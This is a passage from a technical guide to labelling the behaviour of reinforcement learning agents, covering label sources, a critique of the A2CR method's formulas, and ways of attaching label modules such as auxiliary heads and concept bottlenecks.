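*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) trained concept bottlenecks in five environments. An earlier method needed a label for every state the agent met during training, which came to between 1 million and 15 million labels. LICORICE used between 300 and 5,000 labels and still reached nearly the maximum reward.

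It reduces the number of labels needed in three ways, all of which would suit behaviour labels too. It spreads the labelling over several rounds of training, so that the labelled states are ones the agent visits as it improves. It skips frames at random, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. It also trains several concept networks and requests labels where they disagree most. For concepts with distinct values, the disagreement is 1 minus the share of networks that gave the most common answer. If three of five networks output "open" and two output "closed", the disagreement is 0.4, and the state is a better candidate for labelling than one on which all five agree.

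The labels in that experiment were meant to represent careful human labelling, but they came from the simulators' code or the games' memory. When GPT-4o supplied the labels instead, the results depended heavily on the environment. On samples of 50 frames, its error rate was 13% and 30% in two simple grid worlds, 82% in Boxing and 87% in Pong. Agents trained on its labels reached 88% and 83% of the maximum reward in the grid worlds, and less than 25% in Boxing, Pong and CartPole. The error rates in Boxing and Pong were high partly because many of the concepts were exact positions with more than a hundred possible values, and some in Pong could only be worked out from several frames. A model would probably do much better at choosing between "ball to the left" and "ball to the right".

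GPT-4o is also an old model now. *Vision-Language Grounded Task-Context-Aware Imitation Learning for Robotic Disassembly* (2026) compared subtask labels from five newer models with human labels on recorded demonstrations, and GPT-5's labels were the most accurate. In a separate test on a running robot, GPT-5 proposed the right next subtask 97.3% of the time. The Gemini models often output "done" too early or too late, which suggests that the boundaries between subtasks need the most checking.

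Developers can reduce the cost further by labelling only some frames. In *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed concepts for four robot tasks, and people removed any that were ambiguous, invisible to the camera, irrelevant or duplicated, leaving 11 to 21 per task. GPT-5.1 then labelled one frame in every 50, and the next 49 received the same labels. If the robot opens a door halfway through those frames, the remaining labels are wrong. The model was also told to answer "false" whenever it was unsure, so it probably missed concepts more often than it reported ones that weren't there. *PDRVLA* (2026) describes labelling a subset of frames on a much larger scale, with a model that processed 78 million frames, or 4.4% of a collection of robot data.

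Other systems limit the model's mistakes by giving it less to do. *InSight* (2026) has a model assign each frame to a basic movement and check the image against the robot's measured motion. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model writes a program that extracts features, such as a skier's position, from the frames. An error in the program will affect many frames, but a person can find it by reading the code.

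### Writing a rule

The labels that take the least effort to produce come from a rule that reads the simulator's state or the agent's own signals. Once somebody has written the rule, each extra label takes almost no more work. Rules can also fill in sentence templates like those of Nasir and colleagues.

A rule that uses the simulator's state measures that state exactly, so its errors usually come from a badly chosen threshold or a misleading label name. A rule that uses rewards and value estimates works without access to the game's memory, but any error in the critic's estimates carries over into the labels. In either case, people should independently label a small sample to check the rule.

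### A worked choice for a warehouse robot

For example, a robot trained with an actor-critic algorithm might carry bins between shelves and packing stations, in aisles it shares with people. One supervisor watches 20 of these robots and can leave a robot alone, contact someone nearby, send someone to look at it, or stop it.

An obvious first list might be "loading", "unloading", "charging" and "travelling". But the supervisor would leave the robot alone in all four cases, and the list has no place for a robot in trouble. Starting from the supervisor's possible responses gives a different set, with the rules applied from top to bottom:

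| Category | Rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Progressing | The shortest route to the destination is at least 1 m shorter than five seconds ago, or the robot has been at its assigned station for under two minutes | Leave it alone |
| Stopped near a person | Speed below 0.1 m/s, with a person within 3 m | Wait, then contact the person after a minute |
| Stopped alone | Speed below 0.1 m/s, with nobody within 3 m | Send someone to look |
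| Moving with little progress | Anything else | Stop it if this lasts 30 seconds |

The last rule covers every step that the others don't, so each step has a label as long as the sensors work. The rules apply in a fixed order, so no step has two labels. Four categories should be easy to remember, and each has its own response. The thresholds are starting points for the developer to adjust after watching recordings.

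The label "stopped near a person" is less natural than "giving way", but it doesn't assume a purpose. The robot may have stopped because a wheel has jammed, and a supervisor who reads "giving way" might wait for it to move on. For a similar reason, the rules measure progress from the warehouse map instead of from the critic's estimates, which could stay high while the robot drives in circles.

The label could switch back and forth when a robot is close to a threshold, so the screen should show a new label only after it has lasted two seconds. The log should keep the original labels, since rapid switching may be a warning sign. If supervisors often need to know why a robot has stopped alone, a vision-language model could choose from a short list of causes, such as a fallen box. It would run only when a robot stops, and people could check a few hundred of its answers.

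If the robot has all these measurements while it is working, the rules are enough without training a network. A labelling module is useful when some measurements exist only in the simulator. The developer can then compute the labels in the simulator and train the module to predict them from the robot's camera images.

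## Computing labels from reward, value and state change: the A2CR method

A2CR labels each step by measuring how much the agent gained and how much the picture changed. It compares each measurement with a recent average, and the two yes-or-no results determine which of four categories the step falls into. Several details of this calculation affect what a label means.

### Two assumptions about the agent

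Guo and colleagues assume that every action is rational, so they treat even an action that looks pointless as having a purpose unless evidence shows otherwise. They also assume that the agent is "lazy", meaning that it stays in stable surroundings unless something such as a reward draws it out.

The assumptions matter most when the picture changes a lot but the agent gains little, because such a step could otherwise look like a mistake. A rational agent must have had a reason for the step, and a lazy one wouldn't have gone to new surroundings for nothing. Guo and colleagues therefore interpret the step as possible preparation for a later reward and label it "prospect".

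Neither assumption fits Guo and colleagues' agent well. The agent samples its actions, so it sometimes takes an improbable one, and the entropy bonus makes this more common. They found that a weight of 0.1 to 0.3 on this bonus helped the agent finish levels, but they used 0.5 to make its behaviour more varied and failure more likely. Some "prospect" steps are therefore probably accidents, which the rule has no category for.

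### Gain

The gain from a step is

G = w(v(s′) − v(s)) + (1 − w)r

Guo and colleagues call the change in the critic's estimate the indirect gain and the reward the direct gain. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and they set it to 0.5 because they considered the two gains equally important. If the critic's estimate rises from 10 to 12 and the agent earns a reward of 1, then G = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

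With w = 0.5, the formula simplifies to

G = ½[r + v(s′) − v(s)]

G is half the temporal-difference error with no discounting. The agent's own error, δ, includes a discount, so G = ½δ + ½(1 − γ)v(s′). In the example, with γ = 0.9, δ is 1 + 10.8 − 10 = 1.8. Half of that is 0.9, and the second term adds 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, which gives 1.5 again.

The gain measurement therefore largely reflects the critic's judgement of the step, so it isn't independent evidence that the critic is right. In CoinRun, for example, running towards the end wall would probably have registered as a gain wherever the coin was.

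The missing discount also makes G differ from δ. Suppose Mario runs steadily, earning 1 per step, and the critic correctly estimates every state at 10. Then δ = 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, because each step goes as expected, but G is 0.5. The positive G is arguably an improvement, since most people would call steady progress a gain. But the two can also have opposite signs. If the estimate rises from 10 to 10.5 with no reward, G is 0.25 while δ is −0.55, so training makes the action less likely even though its gain is positive.

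*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) gives a reason to view G more favourably, because it shows that the temporal-difference error is equivalent to a shaped reward. Reward shaping adds the change in some score of the state to the ordinary reward. If the score is an accurate value function, shaping credits a delayed reward to the step that made it likely. A well-timed jump over a pit would then show up in G at take-off, before Mario lands.

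That requires a good critic. A one-step error relies on a single prediction of future reward, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that advantage estimates made with an approximate critic need not be unbiased. Developers can rely less on the critic by using generalized advantage estimation, which combines the errors from several steps:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁

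This estimate equals the one-step error when λ is 0. When λ is 1 and the episode is complete, it equals the discounted reward the agent collected from that step on, minus the critic's original value estimate. For example, if δ is 0.2 at take-off, 3 on the next step and 0 afterwards, and γ and λ are both 0.9, the estimate for take-off is 0.2 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.63. A developer could use this estimate in place of G when computing training labels, because those labels can be computed a few steps later.

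The name "gain" is also questionable. *IxDRL* (2023), which describes a toolkit for analysing reinforcement learning agents, uses the temporal-difference error to measure "incongruity", a sign that a situation may be unexpected. It has separate measures for the value of a situation and for how fast the agent is moving towards its goal. A developer who wants to distinguish surprise from ordinary progress should probably measure the two separately as well.

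According to PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, the documentation for the Mario software that Guo and colleagues used, the standard reward consists of the distance Mario moves to the right, a penalty as the clock runs down and a penalty of 15 for dying. It includes nothing for coins or enemies, although Guo and colleagues give collecting gold and defeating opponents as examples of gains. They don't mention changing this reward, so "gain" in their experiments probably means little more than moving right, or reaching a position from which the critic predicts further progress.

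### Measuring the change in the picture

Guo and colleagues' second measurement, state exploration (Sₑ), is how much the picture changes from one frame to the next. A2CR estimates how far the picture has shifted and lines up the two frames before comparing them. Without this step, subtracting one frame from the other would overstate the change whenever the camera moves, because the same scenery would appear in slightly different places.

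It finds the shift by phase correlation. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which describes where its peaks fall. Sliding the image sideways leaves the strengths alone but changes the phases in a pattern that depends on the distance. The method isolates that pattern:

c = F⁻¹[AB\* / |AB\*|]

A and B are the Fourier transforms of the two frames. The asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses the phases of B, so multiplying A by it gives the phase differences between the frames. Dividing by the magnitude discards the strengths of the frequency components. The inverse transform, F⁻¹, converts the phase differences back into an image, which ideally contains a single bright point whose position gives the shift. The image-processing library OpenCV implements the same formula and averages around the brightest point to refine its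 position.

The result is exact only if everything that leaves one edge of the picture comes back at the opposite edge. In a real game, new scenery appears instead, so A2CR first applies a Hamming window, which fades out the edges of both frames. Repeating patterns such as rows of bricks can still produce several bright points. Several simultaneous motions can do the same, according to diplab.it's *Phase Correlation Algorithm*. When Mario runs right and an enemy walks left, the brightest point will usually reflect the motion of the scenery, because the scenery fills most of the picture.

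After lining up the frames, A2CR adds three quantities:

Sₑ = ‖difference in the common area‖ + ‖area that disappeared‖ + ‖area that appeared‖

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Guo and colleagues found that the picture in Mario shifted only horizontally. If it moves by five of its 84 columns, the frames share 79 columns, five disappear on one side and five appear on the other. For games that also scroll vertically, their printed formula adds horizontal and vertical strips of different shapes, so a developer should treat the addition as joining them into one region.

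Less obviously, the last two terms depend on brightness. A strip of five 84-pixel columns contains 420 pixels. If each has a brightness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the strip's norm is 0.6 × √420, or about 12.3. For a dark cave with a brightness of 0.05, the norm is about 1.0. The same amount of scrolling can therefore count as a large change under a bright sky and a small one underground. This matters less if the whole level is equally dark, because the rule compares each step with recent ones. Counting the newly visible pixels instead of summing their brightness is a simple remedy.

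Sₑ also measures exploration only loosely. Mario can run some way across the first screen before the camera starts to follow him, so Sₑ will be fairly small for those steps even though he has never been there before. In a game whose camera scrolls both ways, an agent that kept running up and down the same corridor would get high scores.

### The pool, the threshold and the four categories

A2CR pools measurements from separate copies of the agent and keeps those from the 1,000 most recent steps. For each new step, it draws a random half of the pool and uses the mean of G and the mean of Sₑ in that half as thresholds. A measurement at or above its threshold gets a 1, and a lower one gets a 0.

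| Category | Gain | Change | Examples from Guo and colleagues | What the rule detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1 | 1 | Entering a new level, defeating an opponent | At least average gain and at least average change |
| Self-improvement | 1 | 0 | Collecting gold or equipment | At least average gain and below-average change |
| Hovering | 0 | 0 | Routine actions, standing still | Below-average gain and change |
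| Prospect | 0 | 1 | Early attacks, dangerous exploration | Below-average gain and at least average change |

Suppose the earlier step, with a gain of 1.5, changed the picture less than average. If the mean gain in the pool is 1.0, the step gets a 1 for gain and a 0 for change, so its label is "self-improvement". If the mean gain is 2.0, the step gets a 0 for both and its label is "hovering". The label changes because the agent's recent record is different, even though the state, the action, the reward and the critic's estimates are the same.

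This means a developer doesn't have to choose thresholds for each game, and multiplying every reward and value estimate by ten would leave the labels unchanged. But it also makes labels hard to compare between stages of training or between agents. If 30% of steps are "breakout" both early and late in training, the later ones may represent far greater gains. To make such comparisons, a developer would need to store G, Sₑ and both thresholds with each label, or use fixed thresholds from a reference set of games.

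Relative thresholds can produce misleading labels when an agent is stuck. Suppose that every copy of the agent has been pressed against a pipe for long enough to fill the pool, the critic's estimate is constant, and only the clock changes on the screen. G is zero on most steps, but the penalty makes it negative whenever the clock ticks, so the mean is slightly negative and a gain of zero counts as above average. Because the picture changes only on ticks, every other step has below-average change. The rule would therefore label most steps "self-improvement" and the ticks "prospect". In a real game, animated scenery and small movements in the critic's estimate would make this pattern less regular, but the labels wouldn't be any more sensible.

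The categories also don't distinguish disasters from uneventful steps. If Mario dies in a state with an estimated value of 10, the reward is −15 and the value of the next state is zero, so G = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−15) = −12.5. That gets the same 0 for gain as an uneventful step slightly below average, so the fatal step is labelled "hovering" or "prospect", depending on how much the picture changed. A third level for clearly negative gains would fix this but add more categories.

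Drawing a random half of the pool adds a little noise to the mean. The mean of 500 values drawn from 1,000 typically differs from the mean of all 1,000 by about 3% of the values' standard deviation, so a borderline step can get a different label if the rule runs twice. Guo and colleagues say they sample to shuffle the data, which is unnecessary because order does not affect a mean. Using the whole pool would be simpler and would always give the same answer. The printed formula also divides by half the pool's capacity, which gives the wrong mean until the pool is full. Dividing by the number of values sampled would correct this.

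### What the convergence theorem proves

Guo and colleagues prove that the proportions of the labels converge as training continues. For a measurement such as gain, let μ be its long-run mean and F(x) the long-run share of steps whose gain is x or less. If the distribution of gains during training approaches F and its mean approaches μ, then the share of steps with a 1 for gain approaches F(μ).

The limit appears to be wrong. F(μ) is the share of steps at or below the mean, but the rule gives a 1 to steps at or above it, so for a continuous distribution the limit should be 1 − F(μ). The error seems to occur at the start of the proof, where Guo and colleagues set the label's expected value equal to the share of values at or below the mean.

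The printed and corrected formulas both give 50% for a symmetrical distribution, so nobody would notice the error. If the gains follow an exponential distribution, where most are small and a few are large, about 37% of steps have an above-average gain. The corrected formula gives this figure, but the printed one gives 63%, which is the share of steps below the mean.

A corollary extends the result to the four categories by treating gain and change as independent and multiplying their proportions. If both follow exponential distributions, the printed version gives 40% "breakout" and 14% "hovering", and the corrected version swaps these two figures. "Self-improvement" and "prospect" are 23% each in both versions. The proportions settle in both, so the error affects only the predicted values. But a developer who checks an implementation against the printed formula could mistake correct results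 for a bug.

The theorem also needs a fresh random step for each label. As printed, it compares the same random value with every threshold. Once the thresholds had settled near μ, that value would nearly always be on the same side of them, and the proportion would approach 0 or 1.

High gain and large change are probably not independent in Mario either, since moving right both earns reward and scrolls the picture. Guo and colleagues report label proportions for their trained agents, which allow a rough check. In World 3, 57% of steps had a label with high gain and 50% had one with large change. If the two were independent, about 28.5% of steps would be "breakout", but 35% were. "Breakout" was also more common than independence would imply in the other seven worlds, though only negligibly in World 4. These labels came from the trained Reasoner, not directly from the rule, so some of the association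 may come from the network. Dependence doesn't prevent the label proportions from settling, but multiplying the separate proportions for gain and change gives the wrong limits.

None of this shows that the labels are right. The theorem assumes that the agent's measurements settle, so a rule applied to them should, as expected, produce settled proportions. Swapping the names "breakout" and "hovering" would make both labels misleading, but the proportions would still settle. They can also settle when the agent is failing. Guo and colleagues consider training in World 8 complete even though the agent always fails near the end of the level.

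### The printed loss

The Reasoner learns to predict these labels from the difference between two frames. Guo and colleagues describe its loss as binary cross-entropy for several classes and print it as

L = −Σⱼ yⱼ log σ(pⱼ)

Here yⱼ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other three, pⱼ is the network's output for category j, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because yⱼ is 0 for the wrong categories, only the output for the correct one affects the loss. If the outputs are raw scores, as the sigmoid suggests, the loss does not penalize high scores for the wrong categories.

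A network could therefore get a low loss by giving every category a high score regardless of the input. If all four scores are 5, the printed loss is about 0.007 whichever label is correct, which is almost perfect even though the network hasn't distinguished between the categories.

Either of two standard losses would prevent this. The full binary cross-entropy, as set out in PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss*, has an additional term:

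L = −Σⱼ [yⱼ log σ(pⱼ) + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − σ(pⱼ))]

The new term penalises high scores for wrong categories, and raises the loss in the example to about 15. Ordinary cross-entropy, which PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* describes, instead compares the score of the correct category, k, with all the scores together:

L = −log(exp(pₖ) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ))

With four equal scores, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. The network can reduce it only by raising the correct score relative to the others.

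The pseudocode in the A2CR paper specifies cross-entropy on raw scores, so the experiments may well have used a correct loss. The text also describes pⱼ as a probability. If the four probabilities must add up to 1, raising the correct one lowers the others, but then the sigmoid shouldn't be in the loss, and the loss can't fall below 0.31. Ordinary cross-entropy is the right choice for a similar module because each step has exactly one category.

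Another option is to give the network two outputs, one for gain and one for change, and train both with full binary cross-entropy. This matches the structure of the rule and makes errors easier to diagnose. For example, a developer might find that the network predicts change almost perfectly but predicts gain little better than chance, which would be unsurprising because it receives neither the reward nor the critic's estimates as input.

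### Adapting the rule when states are not images

The formula for gain needs only a reward and a critic, so it works for any kind of state. The measure of state exploration uses phase correlation, which does not apply to a list of sensor readings, so such states need a different measure.

Movement can sometimes be measured directly even when the agent learns from images. According to PyPI, the Mario software reports Mario's horizontal and vertical position after every step. The distance between two positions is easier to compute than Sₑ and doesn't depend on brightness or the camera, but it leaves out changes around Mario, such as an approaching enemy.

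For a state made up of several numbers, a reasonable measure is

S = √Σᵢ((s′ᵢ − sᵢ)/σᵢ)²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in feature i. Suppose a warehouse robot moves 0.5 m in a step, and the standard deviation of its movements is 0.25 m. Its battery also falls by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scaled changes are 2 and 1, so S = √5, or about 2.2. Without the scaling, recording the distance in millimetres would make the battery irrelevant.

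The developer should leave out features that change regardless of what the agent does, such as a clock, and avoid including the same information twice. Features that rarely change need care because their standard deviations can be close to zero. For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the robot is carrying a bin, adding a fixed amount whenever the answer changes is simpler.

If the label contains the word "exploration", the rule should measure novelty instead of change. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) characterises an agent's exploration by how much of the range of possible observations it has covered and how evenly. A simple version for the warehouse would divide the floor into squares and count the robot's visits to each. A robot shuttling between two shelves would score high for change but low for novelty, while one entering an aisle for the first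 time would score high for both.

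## Connecting the module to the agent and training it

Once the labels exist, the developer can connect the module to the agent as a separate network, an extra output on the agent's own layers, or a layer of concepts that the policy has to use. This choice determines whether learning the labels can change the policy and whether correcting a label can change an action.

For each parameter, the gradient of a loss gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and training moves the parameter the other way. A loss has a gradient only for the parameters used to compute the output it measures. The module's loss can therefore change the policy only if the two share layers, in which case training the module can adjust those layers at every update.

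### A separate network

A2CR uses a separate network. Its connections look like this:

state → shared layers → actor → action

state → shared layers → critic → value estimate

difference between two states → Reasoner's own layers → label

There are two losses, and training minimises them separately:

agent loss = actor loss + 0.5 × critic loss − 0.5 × entropy

module loss = cross-entropy between the Reasoner's output and the pseudo-label

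The critic's estimates help determine the pseudo-label, but the label is then a fixed target, so no gradient from the module loss reaches the actor or the critic. The Reasoner has the same arrangement of image-processing layers as the agent and one more fully connected layer than the actor.

Guo and colleagues trained the actor and critic with 16 copies of the agent playing in parallel. Four more copies, the collectors, played with the actor's current parameters and supplied the Reasoner's training data. Each group had a budget of 20 million frames. The pool of recent steps holds only 1,000 steps, so the four collectors replace its contents after playing 250 steps each, and the labelling thresholds adjust as the agent improves.

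The collectors are meant to keep data collection from interfering with the agent's training. But reusing steps that the 16 training copies have already taken wouldn't interfere either, because the Reasoner's gradients stop at its own parameters. It would also save up to 20 million frames of play, which matters if the simulator is slow. In the published pseudocode, the pool stores each step's gain, state exploration and label, but not the difference between the states. A developer who wants to train on batches drawn from the pool has to store that difference too.

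Guo and colleagues make it optional to start the Reasoner only after four-fifths of training, which avoids learning from a poor critic's labels. At the same pace, the collectors would then need about 4 million frames. Anyone watching the earlier stages couldn't use the trained network, but a developer could still compute labels directly from the rule.

According to Guo and colleagues, A2CR doesn't compromise the original agent's performance. They report average scores ranging from 1,355 in World 2 to 2,953 in World 4, but none for an agent trained without the Reasoner. The claim is still credible because it follows from the design.

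However, sharing a gradient cap between the policy and the module can break this separation. Many training programs cap the length of the gradient to prevent large updates. Suppose the cap is 0.5, the policy's gradient has a length of 0.3 and the module's has a length of 1.2. Capping them together multiplies both by about 0.4, so the policy's gradient shrinks by 60% because of the module's. Giving each network its own optimiser and its own cap avoids this.

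The developer can check the separation by training twice from the same random seed, once with the module and once without it. If the module has its own random number generator and the hardware gives repeatable results, the two runs should have identical policy parameters after a thousand updates.

A module built as a separate network can still learn from the agent's internal layers if the developer blocks the gradient where the module reads them. Training the module then doesn't change the policy, and the module can use the same features as the policy. However, the module can't improve those features, so its labels may be less accurate than those of a network that learns its own.

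### An auxiliary head on shared layers

If the developer doesn't block the gradient, the module becomes an auxiliary head. STRAT, the method of Nasir and colleagues, has these connections:

observation → shared layers with memory → actor → action

observation → shared layers with memory → critic → value estimate

observation → shared layers with memory → extra head → five-line description

Training minimises a single total:

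total loss = actor loss + 0.5 × critic loss − 0.05 × entropy + λ × description loss

The weight λ sets how strongly the descriptions shape the shared layers, and Nasir and colleagues set it to 1. Their main aim was to help the agent learn. When rewards are rare, the shared layers learn little from the usual losses, but they can learn from the descriptions at every step.

STRAT was tested in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of generated puzzles in a small grid world. The agent sees a 5 by 5 area of a 9 by 9 grid and has 243 steps to reach a goal, such as holding a particular object. It may first have to create that object by bringing other objects together. Nobody tells the agent the goal or the rules. It earns a reward only if it succeeds, and the reward is larger if it finishes sooner.

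The head fills in a fixed template, using labels that a program computes during play:

| Line | What the head predicts | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Coordinates and heading | Simulator's state |
| Goal | The goal, such as "near purple square" | Definition of the task |
| Subgoal | The next step towards the goal | A plan worked out backwards from the goal through the rules |
| Action | The last action, and whether it made the agent "closer", "farther" or "same" | The action taken, and the change in the critic's estimate |
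| Inventory | The object the agent is holding, if any | Simulator's state after the action |

Most of this describes the situation rather than the behaviour, so only the action line is close to a behaviour label. "Closer" means that the critic's estimate rose by more than 0.00001, which is A2CR's indirect gain reduced to its sign, so the agent can get this label while moving away from an object. Nasir and colleagues also tried labels based on actual distance, and the agents learned about equally well, sometimes better. Distance-based labels are preferable where a simulator can measure distance, because "closer" then has the meaning readers expect.

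The description has 90 positions for words and numbers, but only 24 of them vary. A head that had learned only the template would therefore get 73% of the positions right. The loss is averaged over all 90 positions, so once the head has learned the template, an average error of 1 on the varying positions adds only about 0.27 to the loss. A developer who copies the design should measure accuracy on the varying positions alone.

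Nasir and colleagues compared STRAT with an otherwise identical PPO agent on 60 tasks, 15 at each level of difficulty, with 10 random seeds per task:

| Level | What the task requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ("Placed") | Reach or hold an object already on the grid | Both methods solved the tasks about equally well |
| Medium ("Go-hold") | Create an object, then reach or hold it | STRAT did better on every task, often by a wide margin |
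| Hard ("Beside") | Create an object and put one object beside another | STRAT did better on 40%; neither method solved the rest |
| Hardest ("Align") | Line up two objects as a step towards creating the goal object | Neither method solved the tasks |

The results on the medium tasks are strong evidence that a descriptive head can help an agent learn, but weaker evidence that it helps because the descriptions are readable. The labels contain information about the hidden goal and rules that the PPO agent never received in any form, and Nasir and colleagues did not compare STRAT with an ordinary auxiliary task, such as predicting the next observation.

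Ablations that removed parts of the description suggest that the hidden goal was not the main source of the gain. On one medium task, an agent whose head predicted only the goal and subgoal had an average return of about 0.1. Removing the position line also hurt performance badly, but a head that predicted only position and action worked well. The goal may have helped so little because the head could memorise it. If each agent trained on a single task, as the separate learning curves imply, its goal line never changed.

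Nasir and colleagues conclude that the agent needs every part of the description. But on a second medium task, the agent had a lower average return with the full description than with two shorter versions, one without the action line and one with only position and action. A developer should therefore test whether each line helps the agent, but may keep a line that helps only the reader.

Changing λ or the threshold for "closer" had little effect on how quickly the agents learned but affected their final return, so both need tuning. STRAT also worked with a different kind of memory network, though the evidence comes from one easy task and one hard one.

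To find out what the shared layers had learned, the researchers trained simple classifiers on their output at 40 points during training. The classifiers extracted facts, such as whether the target was in view, much more easily from STRAT agents than from PPO agents. This shows that the information was available to the actor, but not that the actor used it. Nasir and colleagues describe the predicted text as a readable account of what the agent believes, but they didn't test it with users.

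### What sharing can cost

Sharing layers can also make the agent worse. Suppose that, for one shared parameter, the agent's usual loss has a gradient of 1 and the label loss has a gradient of −2. If the label loss is weighted by λ, the combined gradient is 1 − 2λ. With λ = 0.25, it is 0.5, so training still moves the parameter in the direction that helps the policy. With λ = 1, it is −1, so the update improves the labels but makes the policy worse.

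Zakershahrak (2025), in *Interpretable by Design*, measured this kind of trade-off with QDIN, a network that chooses actions and also answers questions about its surroundings, such as which squares the agent can reach within a given number of steps, how long a path is, and which of two goals is better. QDIN isn't a labelling module, because its answers describe the world rather than the agent's behaviour, but it has the same problem of fitting two jobs into shared layers.

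The score for reachability is the number of squares in both the predicted set and the correct set, divided by the number in at least one of them. If each set contains ten squares and they have nine in common, the score is 9/11, or 0.82.

| Training | Return | Reachability score | Average error in path length | Goal comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control only | 0.89 | 0.72 | 8.4 | 74% |
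| Mixed | 0.82 | 0.97 | 2.1 | 88% |
| Questions only | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 92% |

Mixed training kept 92% of the return and greatly improved the answers. The 92% figure is probably the best available estimate of how much sharing reduces the return, but it comes from deterministic grid worlds of 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 squares, where a program can compute every correct answer.

Zakershahrak gives more weight to the last row, and takes it as a sign that accurate knowledge and good control need different representations. However, that network was not trained to earn rewards, so a poor return was to be expected whatever its representations. The row does support the more modest warning that an accurate output is weak evidence of how well the agent acts.

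Return fell in QDIN and rose in STRAT, perhaps because QDIN's control-only agent was already doing well. In STRAT's medium tasks, the plain agent often learned very little, so it had less return to lose. An auxiliary head is therefore riskier for an agent that already learns its task without one.

QDIN has a specialised head for each type of question, which adds about 40% to the number of parameters. Removing the specialisation reduced the reachability score by 0.18 and the return by 0.04. Training on some types of question together improved the results for each, but mixing all types equally could cause interference.

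Zakershahrak also checked whether QDIN's confidence matched its accuracy after temperature scaling, which divides each of the trained network's raw scores by a constant, T, before converting it into a probability. A score of 4 becomes 98% without scaling and 88% with T = 2. T is chosen using data that the network did not train on. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. When the 20% of questions on which QDIN was least confident were left out, it got 95% of the rest right.

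A labelling module could use the same method and display "unsure" instead of a doubtful label. But if it learned from pseudo-labels, its confidence would only indicate whether it had reproduced the rule that generated them.

### A concept bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck, the output that people read is also the policy's input:

state → concept predictor → concepts → actor → action

The predictor must produce the concepts before the agent acts, so it can't use A2CR's categories, which depend on the state after the action. Suitable concepts usually describe the situation rather than the agent's behaviour, so the predictor isn't strictly a labelling module.

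A developer can train both parts together with

total loss = agent loss + λ × concept loss

or alternate between them. In each round of labelling, Ye and colleagues train the predictor, freeze it, and then train the actor with PPO. In complex environments, an actor can get stuck with habits from the early rounds, so they train a new one from scratch in the last round. An extra penalty keeps its action probabilities close to those of the previous actor. The new actor then visits similar states, and the labelled frames remain relevant.

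Their agents came close to the maximum reward, which was the score of a PPO agent that received the true concepts. Predicting the concepts therefore reduced the reward very little, but the comparison doesn't measure how much reward an agent loses by having to use concepts at all.

That loss can be large if there are too few concepts. Two yes-or-no concepts can distinguish only four situations. Raman and colleagues trained PPO agents with six seeds and found that two concepts limited the reward in CartPole to 38 on a scale of 0 to 100. With three concepts, the reward reached 77 when the predictors were 95% accurate, but no more than 43 when they were 85% accurate. An accuracy of 95% was enough for a reward of 93 in the grid world MiniGrid, but not for a near-optimal reward in Pong or a simulation of insulin dosing. More accurate predictors mainly made training in MiniGrid faster, and more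 concepts raised the best reward the agent could reach.

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, compared an agent that has a bottleneck with an unrestricted one. He trained a PPO agent to play Go on a 7 by 7 board, froze its image-processing layers, and grouped their output into 64 clusters. He then trained a new policy that received only the number of the current cluster. The new policy won 99.1% of its games against the program GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the original agent.

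The opponent was too easy for this result to show whether the bottleneck makes the policy worse. In another of Pravetz's experiments, a policy that gave the same output whatever was on the board won 97.2% of its games. When he applied the same method to the Atari game Breakout, the bottleneck policy did no better than an agent acting at random. The clusters also have no names, so someone would still have to work out what each one means.

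The main advantage of a bottleneck is that a person can change an action by correcting a concept. In DoorKey, a grid world with a locked door, Ye and colleagues show two cases in which the agent had the wrong value for whether the door was open, and correcting that one concept corrected the action. They also added errors to the concepts in four environments, which greatly reduced the reward. The reward rose again as they restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the most useful.

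Pravetz replaced the cluster number 2,500 times, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of cases. How often a cluster came up was a poor guide to its importance. Replacing the policy's moves with random ones whenever the most common cluster came up (33% of the time) reduced the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Doing the same for a cluster that came up 15.4% of the time reduced it to 51.8%.

A program made all these corrections, using true values or chosen replacements. A person would have to notice the mistake in time, which is hard in a fast game. The choice of concepts also limits what a correction can achieve. Raman and colleagues corrected a random half of the concepts in deliberately weakened agents. In MiniGrid, agents with concepts from the team's selection method earned 87% more than those with any other set, but in Boxing the advantage was only 0.5%.

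A correction may also leave other information untouched. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, built a bottleneck for teams of agents that learn action values instead of using an actor. Each concept is a blend of two lists of numbers,

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Setting p to 1 leaves only c⁺, but c⁺ is itself computed from the agent's history and can contain more than the concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that such leakage is a general weakness of these models. A single yes-or-no value for each concept leaves less room for it.

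### Choosing a connection and testing its cost

A separate network is the safest default. It suits an agent whose policy must not change, and any label that depends on what happened after the action. An auxiliary head is worth trying when a plain agent rarely earns a reward and the simulator can supply the labels. A bottleneck is the right choice if someone needs to change the agent's action by correcting the module's output, and a manageable list of concepts covers the information the policy needs.

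The developer can then proceed as follows:

1. Decide how much return the agent can afford to lose, before seeing any results. For a warehouse robot, this might be 2% of its deliveries.

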